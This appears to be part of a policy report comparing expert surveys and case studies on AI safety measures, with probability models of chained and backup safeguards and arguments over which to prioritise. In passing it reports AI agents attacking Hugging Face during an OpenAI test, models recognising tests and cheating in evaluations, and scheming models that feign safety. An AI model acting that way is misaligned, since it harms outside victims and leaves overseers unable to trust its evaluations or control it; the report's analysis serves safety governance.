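| **Schuett and colleagues' 51 experts, 2023** | 50 practices for developers | Risk assessment, capability tests, outside audits, usage limits and red teaming | Developers should do it |
| **76 experts, 2024** | 27 measures in four areas of risk | Incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessment before release | It helps with many risks |
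| **Romanosky and colleagues' 24 experts, 2025** | 11 legal and policy categories | Incentives to disclose risks; voluntary standards | It is desirable and could happen |
| **Gekker and colleagues' 14 workshop experts** | 68 security projects, by importance | Deterring theft and sabotage; sharing information on threats | It matters for security |
| **The same 14 and seven more** | The same projects, by cost-effectiveness | A collection of guidance; audit protocols | One more project would add a lot for its cost |
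| **59 AI safety leaders, 2026** | Fields that need more resources | Advocacy; policy and governance | The community does too little of it |

Much of the disagreement arises because the experts were given different options. The security workshop ranked only security projects, so it could not compare security with evaluation or regulation. The safety leaders chose between whole fields, such as policy and governance, which could include most of the measures on the other lists. How finely a survey divides a measure can also affect its ranking, since one broad option attracts support that several narrow ones would split.

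How highly experts rank audits depends a lot on the wording. Audits were among the top-ranked measures in 2023 and 2024, and audit protocols did well on both security rankings, but the RAND panel rated mandatory audits among the least promising options. These results are compatible. Many experts think outside audits are useful, but the RAND panel, made up of Americans, doubted in early 2025 that requiring them was wise or politically possible.

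A similar difference separates the RAND panel from the 272 experts, who held governments, regulators and standards bodies highly responsible for addressing nearly every risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises that study, concludes that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. But the experts judged who should be responsible, not whether mandatory rules would work better than voluntary ones. An expert could hold governments responsible and still expect them to do the job badly or not at all.

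The total effect of a measure can also differ greatly from its marginal effect. In 2023, Karnofsky rated security low on one and high on the other, and the two security rankings from 2026 show the same kind of split between individual projects. The safety leaders answered a question about marginal effects, whereas the 2023 and 2024 surveys did not ask respondents to account for existing work. Technical research could therefore rank near the bottom of one list and near the top of another without any expert changing their mind.

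The panels also consist mostly of people who already work on AI risk. The median safety leader gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 10% chance of a different kind of catastrophe if progress is rapid. A high estimate does not by itself favour one measure over another. If audits removed a tenth of the risk and security removed a fifth, security would be better whether the risk started at 2% or 25%. But people who expect disaster will accept more expensive measures, and people who mainly fear a human dictator will choose different measures from those who mainly fear misaligned AI.

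The panels are not fully independent of one another. Elie Alhajjar co-wrote the RAND study of legal measures and is a contributing author of the study of 272 experts, and most of that study's contributing authors were members of its panel. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, is a senior author of the security rankings. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between two surveys weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were separate.

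Experts most consistently support sharing information about dangers. Incident reporting ranked near the top in 2024, and incentives to disclose risks ranked near the top in the RAND panel. In the published security rankings, information and incident sharing was second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Sharing information may rank well partly because it is cheap and few people object to it. Its effect on risk depends on what people do with the information. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite a clear warning about their agents.

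### The missing estimate

None of these studies estimates how much each measure alone would reduce catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues come closest with their two scenarios, but they say they did not ask which measures would work. They recommend a separate Delphi study on the effectiveness and practicality of individual measures.

Such a study would have to define each measure precisely, for example as SL4 security at every frontier developer by 2028, or an annual audit that can stop a release. It would also have to cover combinations, because the measures depend on one another. With four measures, each either in place or not, there are 16 combinations. Few experts would have a considered view on all of them, so researchers might have to ask different experts about different combinations.

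The existing figures do not set an upper limit on how much a single measure could reduce risk. The 272 experts expected pragmatic efforts to lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, but they may not have counted expensive steps such as SL5 security or a long pause in development as pragmatic. One of those steps could in principle reduce the risk by more than all the efforts the experts had in mind combined.

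## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and the arguments over priority

The seven cases suggest why it is hard to estimate what each measure would achieve on its own. A measure usually worked only as well as some other measure allowed.

| Case | What revealed the danger | What acted on it | What failed | What the outcome depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** | Evaluation, which could no longer rule out help with biological weapons | Lab practice: the ASL-3 safeguards | Lab practice: the promise to pause | What the promise would cost while rivals carried on |
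| **Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5** | Evaluation, by Anthropic and then AISI; for Fable 5, Amazon's researchers | Lab practice restricted Mythos; a government order suspended Fable 5 | Security: a contractor's login let outsiders in | How soon rivals had similar models, and how fast maintainers fixed flaws |
| **Three measurements** | Evaluation, with unclear results | Nobody had to act | Evaluation: a small sample, models that recognised tests, cheating | Scoring rules and evidence from outside the tests |
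| **The Hugging Face attack** | OpenAI's own alerts, then the victim's monitoring | The victim cut off the agents; OpenAI later paused training | Lab practice: containment and the response to warnings | Whether staff acted on an alert |
| **Protection of model weights** | Security assessments and expert judgement | Lab practice: defences against most criminals | Security: no adequate defence against leading states | Cost, and years of preparation |
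| **Safety laws** | Company incidents and existing frameworks | Standards: new duties, and Europe's first requests for information | Too early to tell; the state laws miss many near misses | Enforcement, and what companies put in their frameworks |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Evaluation with access to internal records | Lab practice: OpenAI says it patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards | Monitoring: redactions hid much of the evidence | The terms each company granted |

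Unclear evidence was the main obstacle in the three measurements, and it also weakened Anthropic's old policy. In the other cases, people generally knew enough to act, and the outcome depended more on their authority and incentives.

How much acting would set the companies back explains their largest decisions better than the strength of the evidence does. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards without compelling evidence that the risk was high, but gave up its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant stopping for years. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when doing so meant a delay of a few weeks. The June 2026 case is an exception, because OpenAI could have stopped one test with little disruption, but the staff who saw the alert judged that it could continue.

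### How the measures depend on one another

Testing a model reduces risk only if someone has to act on the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how company policies try to ensure this. Developers commit that when a model approaches a capability threshold, they will protect its weights from more sophisticated thieves and add safeguards before deploying it.

The people who must respond are mostly inside the company. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind's internal councils review and approve the company's response. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates the model and reports to company leaders and a board committee. Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

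Access helps embedded evaluators find dangers, but a customer, a regulator or the company itself still has to respond to what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, beginning with expertise and independence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two items as sufficient access and freedom to publish. The power to halt work is not on the list. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

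Promises to act need tests that people can trust. If a test misses the danger, it never triggers the promise, and if the result is ambiguous, the company decides what it means. Bowman (2024), who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, set out in *The Checklist* what he thought the company would have to do for AI to go well. He wanted tests for each level of danger ready one level early, with results clear enough to convince outsiders that similar models elsewhere needed the same protection. He also warned against tests that trigger too early, because the strictest precautions could be extremely expensive.

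A company can rely less on such tests by assuming that its model is dangerous. Until 2025 developers mostly argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman objected in *AI Lab Watch* that their evaluation reports mostly didn't support these claims. In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, but that safeguards prevented it. Their safety claims therefore depend on tests of the safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, whereas Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing.

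A restriction or a pause lasts only while the weights are secure and rivals hold back. Stein-Perlman points out that stopping extremists from stealing the weights may not be enough to keep the weights from them, because a more capable thief could take the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. A rival can also end a restriction's effect by releasing a comparable model, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.5 within weeks of the restriction on Mythos Preview.

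Standards need tests to refer to and auditors to run those tests. They also depend on lab practice, since Stelling and colleagues observe that legislation increasingly treats companies' own frameworks as a way to hold them accountable. An auditor can't easily check a vague framework, which is one reason the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

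Bowman called the lack of trusted outside organisations to judge safety arguments the most urgent problem that Anthropic could not directly address. He wanted several, well known enough that a developer would look suspicious if it avoided them. Two years later Anthropic was working with three evaluators and holding early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Even experienced evaluators depend on the companies for evidence. For its report on risks in February and March 2026, METR let each participating company approve which of its confidential information could be published.

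Companies need tests to identify which models justify strong security. In *What AI companies should do*, his list of priorities for responsible developers, Stein-Perlman suggests that the strongest security might reasonably cost up to $10 billion to set up and another $10 billion a year, and slow research by up to 75%. No company would accept that for a model that can do little harm. Companies can use test results to decide when to switch such protection on, but the results come too late to guide when they start building it, because construction takes years.

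### A worked example

These dependences resemble a chain, in which every link has to hold. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test reveals a model's danger with probability 0.8. If it does, the developer acts with probability 0.5. If the developer acts, the model or an equivalent stays out of dangerous hands with probability 0.5. The chance of averting the harm is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

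Improving the test from 0.8 to 0.9 raises this to 0.225. Adding the same 0.1 to the chance that the developer acts, or to the chance that the model stays out of dangerous hands, raises it to 0.24. The same addition helps most at the weakest link because it is multiplied by the larger probabilities of the other links.

Strengthening the weakest link gains 0.04, which is 1.6 times the 0.025 gained by improving the test. It is therefore the better investment only if it costs less than 1.6 times as much.

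Improvements in a chain also reinforce one another. Adding 0.1 to each of the three probabilities raises the result by 0.124, to 0.324, while the gains from raising each one alone add up to only 0.105. But even a perfect test prevents no harm if developers never act on the results.

Backups work differently, because only one of them has to succeed to prevent harm. Suppose three defences each fail half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.5, and two of the three add no protection.

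Real backups usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a single cause disables all three defences a fifth of the time, and each still fails half the time overall. When that cause is absent, each must fail with probability 0.375, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The chance that all three fail is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³, or about 0.24, which is nearly twice the 0.125 for independent defences. The shared cause accounts for 0.2 of that 0.24, so removing it would reduce the risk more than adding a fourth defence that the same cause could disable.

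### Which cases are chains and which are backups

The restriction of Mythos Preview could work only if tests found the ability, Anthropic held the model back, and unapproved users and rivals remained without an equivalent. Anthropic's old promise to pause also depended on every step in a sequence, and it failed at the decision to act. The state laws depend on more steps. A company must notice a danger, report it and follow its own framework, and officials must then enforce the rules.

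RAND designed its security layers as backups, and OpenAI had several possible backups when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI itself controlled most of them, and it was not using its classifiers or monitors on the test. Only Hugging Face's own defence worked. An outside defender doesn't share the developer's blind spots, which is a good reason to help likely victims protect themselves.

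Embedded evaluators can also back up a company's own testing, but they are less independent when the company chooses what they see. A model that recognises tests is a more serious problem, because it could mislead several evaluators at once. Using different methods, such as examining training records as well as the model's answers, would help more than having three organisations repeat the same test.

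The three American laws are so similar that an incident outside California's reporting rules will usually fall outside New York's and Illinois' too. Europe's Code is broader, so it is more likely to cover such an incident.

Theft of the weights is the clearest example of a shared cause of failure, because it defeats refusal training, filters, access limits and monitoring at once. Adding another filter to the company's own system would not prevent misuse of the stolen copy.

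### Two published lists of priorities

Bowman divided his checklist into three periods. He set 19 goals for the period before AI can replace people in all work they can do remotely, and six more for the period when it can. He set none for the time after AI becomes broadly superhuman, because he hoped that Anthropic would have no major decisions left to make by then.

Bowman ranked few of the goals, but he called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the first period, subject to potentially very demanding safety limits, because Anthropic's safety research depends on access to the most advanced models. That access is a real advantage, but Anthropic also earns money from those models, and staying close to the frontier conflicts with holding back. Bowman addressed the conflict by asking the company to prepare for a pause, so that stopping would damage its finances and morale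 without destroying it. He was giving his own opinion and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with some of it.

Stein-Perlman lists security first, then precautions against models that deceive their developer, prevention of misuse, outside review of deployment decisions, and a plan for very powerful AI. He considered these measures important and cheap enough for a responsible company to adopt even if its rivals did not. He was less confident about preventing misuse and about outside review, which he thought might achieve little if only one company did it.

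The two men wanted many of the same things but disagreed about when the strongest security would become necessary. Bowman planned for protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks when AI first becomes able to replace researchers, and against those attacks as well during his second period. One reader of the checklist thought this could be too late, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research would already justify a top-priority operation by a state. The reader argued that if such models arrive soon, having extreme security ready for them is the most important intervention at the margin.

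### The weakest link first

Which safeguard is weakest depends on the route to catastrophe. This matters because, among safeguards that depend on one another, the weakest limits what the others can achieve and so seems the obvious one to strengthen first. For theft by a leading state, it is security. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it was containment and the response to warnings, because OpenAI already had evidence of what such models could do.

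Stein-Perlman ranks the risks from theft and misaligned models well above misuse by ordinary customers, which he thinks companies largely know how to prevent. He also expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, and says that in the worst case companies could stop offering their models widely. These last two claims are the least convincing part of his ranking, because the first serious misuse of biology could itself be a pandemic, and companies have a strong incentive to delay withdrawing a profitable product.

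A link may also be weak because it is hard to strengthen, as Anthropic found with its ASL-4 requirements. The argument for starting with the weakest link is strongest when people know which link it is, nothing else can do its job, and improving it doesn't take much more money or effort than improving the others.

### The slowest to build first

Some measures have to start early because later spending can't speed them up much. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish wrote in early 2024 that SL5 could take five years of research and development, so work begun then might not finish until early 2029. RAND also warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investment to start immediately.

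Stein-Perlman adds that developers should concentrate now on physical work, such as building or converting data centres, because by the time companies need the strongest security, AI should be able to help a lot with the software but won't speed up construction much. He wants companies to be able to switch on extreme security within about three months of deciding to. He argues that a promise not to build a dangerous model until its weights are secure would not be enough, because a company that hasn't prepared will either break the promise or stop for a long time while less careful rivals go ahead.

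How much a delay matters depends on when the danger arrives. If preparation takes two years and a company waits a year before starting, the delay matters only if a dangerous model arrives during the third year. Before then, the company would have been unprepared even without the delay, and after then it would be ready despite it. If the chance of arrival in the third year is 25%, a figure made up for illustration, the delay adds 25 percentage points to the chance of facing the danger unprepared. This example ignores the value of partly finished security, but it shows why both very short and very long forecasts weaken the case for rushing.

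Preparing auditors and tests also takes time. Bowman wanted developers to start testing for the highest levels of danger long before the tests seemed necessary, because a good test needs many rounds of improvement. A larger laboratory trial of AI help for novices would also have to begin well before anyone needed the result. Starting with the slowest measure therefore means starting with whatever would take longest to finish relative to the time available, which may not be security, provided people will still need it when it is ready.

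### The most neglected first

Extra effort usually achieves less in a field where many people already work. The AI Lab Watch (2025) scorecard offers a rough way to look for neglected measures. It gives each category of safety work a weight and marks each company in each category. Multiplying a category's weight by the marks a company missed gives the points the company could still gain there.

| Category, July 2025 | Weight | Anthropic's mark | Points Anthropic lacked | Points OpenAI lacked |
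|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | 27% | 44% | 15.1 | 18.4 |
| **Preventing harm from scheming models** | 21% | 3% | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| **Boosting safety research** | 14% | 68% | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| **Preventing misuse** | 12% | 12% | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| **Preparing for extreme security** | 12% | 3% | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| **Sharing information about risk** | 8% | 35% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| **Planning** | 6% | 14% | 5.2 | 6.0 |

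By this measure, both companies had the most to gain from preparing for scheming models, which pretend to be safe while working against their developer. Risk assessment came second because it has the largest weight, even though it was one of their better-scoring areas. Extreme security came only third, although its scores were close to the lowest.

The weights do not match the order of Stein-Perlman's written list, which puts security first. Theft and misuse also count for 12% each, although he thinks theft matters more. One reason for these mismatches is that he weighted each category by both its importance and how much its criteria reveal about a company. In a discussion of the launch, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. The calculation is useful for spotting gaps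 but too rough for dividing a budget.

A company may also get low marks because it keeps its best defences secret, or because the work is too hard for anyone to have made progress. Neglect is a good reason to invest when more people could achieve something and the existing effort is small for reasons unrelated to the work's value. Weight security partly meets these conditions, because the company pays for it while much of the benefit goes to others. The marks date from July 2025. OpenAI has since required monitoring of its most capable models' training, so it may now neglect the danger of scheming models less.

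### The measure that makes rivals move together first

A developer that slows down alone can lose the lead that makes its caution useful. Stein-Perlman was prepared to accept a 75% slowdown for extreme security. If a company slowed by that much and an equally fast rival did not, it would fall three quarters of a month behind every month and lose a six-month lead in eight months. In his post on safeguards, Stein-Perlman concludes that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone at present, though he still wants companies to prepare for it.

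Several companies put this worry into their frameworks. By Stein-Perlman's account, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said its measures were recommendations for the whole industry and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. xAI's framework had no such clause.

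If every company waits for the others, none acts, even if all would prefer to act together. A law or an agreement with inspections can break that deadlock. This is the best reason to put standards first, and it is most persuasive when rivals are close, acting alone is expensive and outsiders can check whether everyone complies. Security levels currently don't meet the last condition because companies can't easily prove which level they have reached.

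Stein-Perlman suggests that, in the meantime, a company could keep its security substantially better than its rivals', prepare to demonstrate this, state publicly that competition is making everyone's security inadequate, and try to negotiate a joint improvement. These steps cost much less than SL5, and a later agreement could build on them.

A shared rule also spreads its own mistakes to every company. Bowman proposed checking for this with the LeCun Test, which he named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A policy passes if it would keep another developer safe, or at least make its failure obvious, even when the person carrying it out there thinks the danger is mostly nonsense. The state laws would probably fail, since a sceptic could comply by writing an empty framework. Europe's Code would do better because independent evaluators and the Commission can challenge the sceptic's judgement.

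Waiting for common rules is a poor excuse for neglecting easy measures. OpenAI could have investigated its agents' message board in May without falling behind its competitors. The Future of Life Institute goes further and recommends that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause. This advice makes most sense if pauses are short, like OpenAI's, or if other companies follow when one pauses. The 2026 cases do not settle whether others would follow, because both companies that paused had had incidents of their own.

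### Some of each under uncertainty

People who can't tell which of these arguments is right may prefer to spread their effort, and Bowman's long list is effectively a plan to do so. To see how much this matters, suppose that in the invented chain from earlier, a budget can add a total of 0.15 to the three probabilities, at the same price for each.

| How the 0.15 is spent | Chance of averting harm |
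|---|---|
| **All on the test** | 0.238 |
| **Equally on all three** | 0.257 |
| **All on one of the weaker links** | 0.260 |
| **Equally on the two weaker links** | 0.265 |

The best choice beats an equal split by less than one percentage point, while spending everything on the strongest link is clearly worse. Someone who doesn't know which links are weak would therefore lose little by splitting the money equally, and would avoid the worst mistake.

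Spreading money across several measures works best when the first part of each measure's budget achieves the most. If half the money buys 70% of a measure's benefit, two half-funded measures of equal value achieve more than one fully funded measure. Testing and incident reporting probably work this way. A sealed data centre does not, because attackers can exploit any unfinished part, although partial security still keeps out weaker attackers. A funder who gives a little to everything could therefore end up with many useful tests but no data centre secure enough to hold a dangerous model.

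Developers can also handle uncertainty by deciding now what they will do if warning signs appear. Stein-Perlman recommends these if-then commitments partly because they should satisfy both people who expect warning signs and people who don't. Developers can agree on such commitments without agreeing on how great the danger is, but the commitments suit only measures that developers can put in place quickly once a sign appears.
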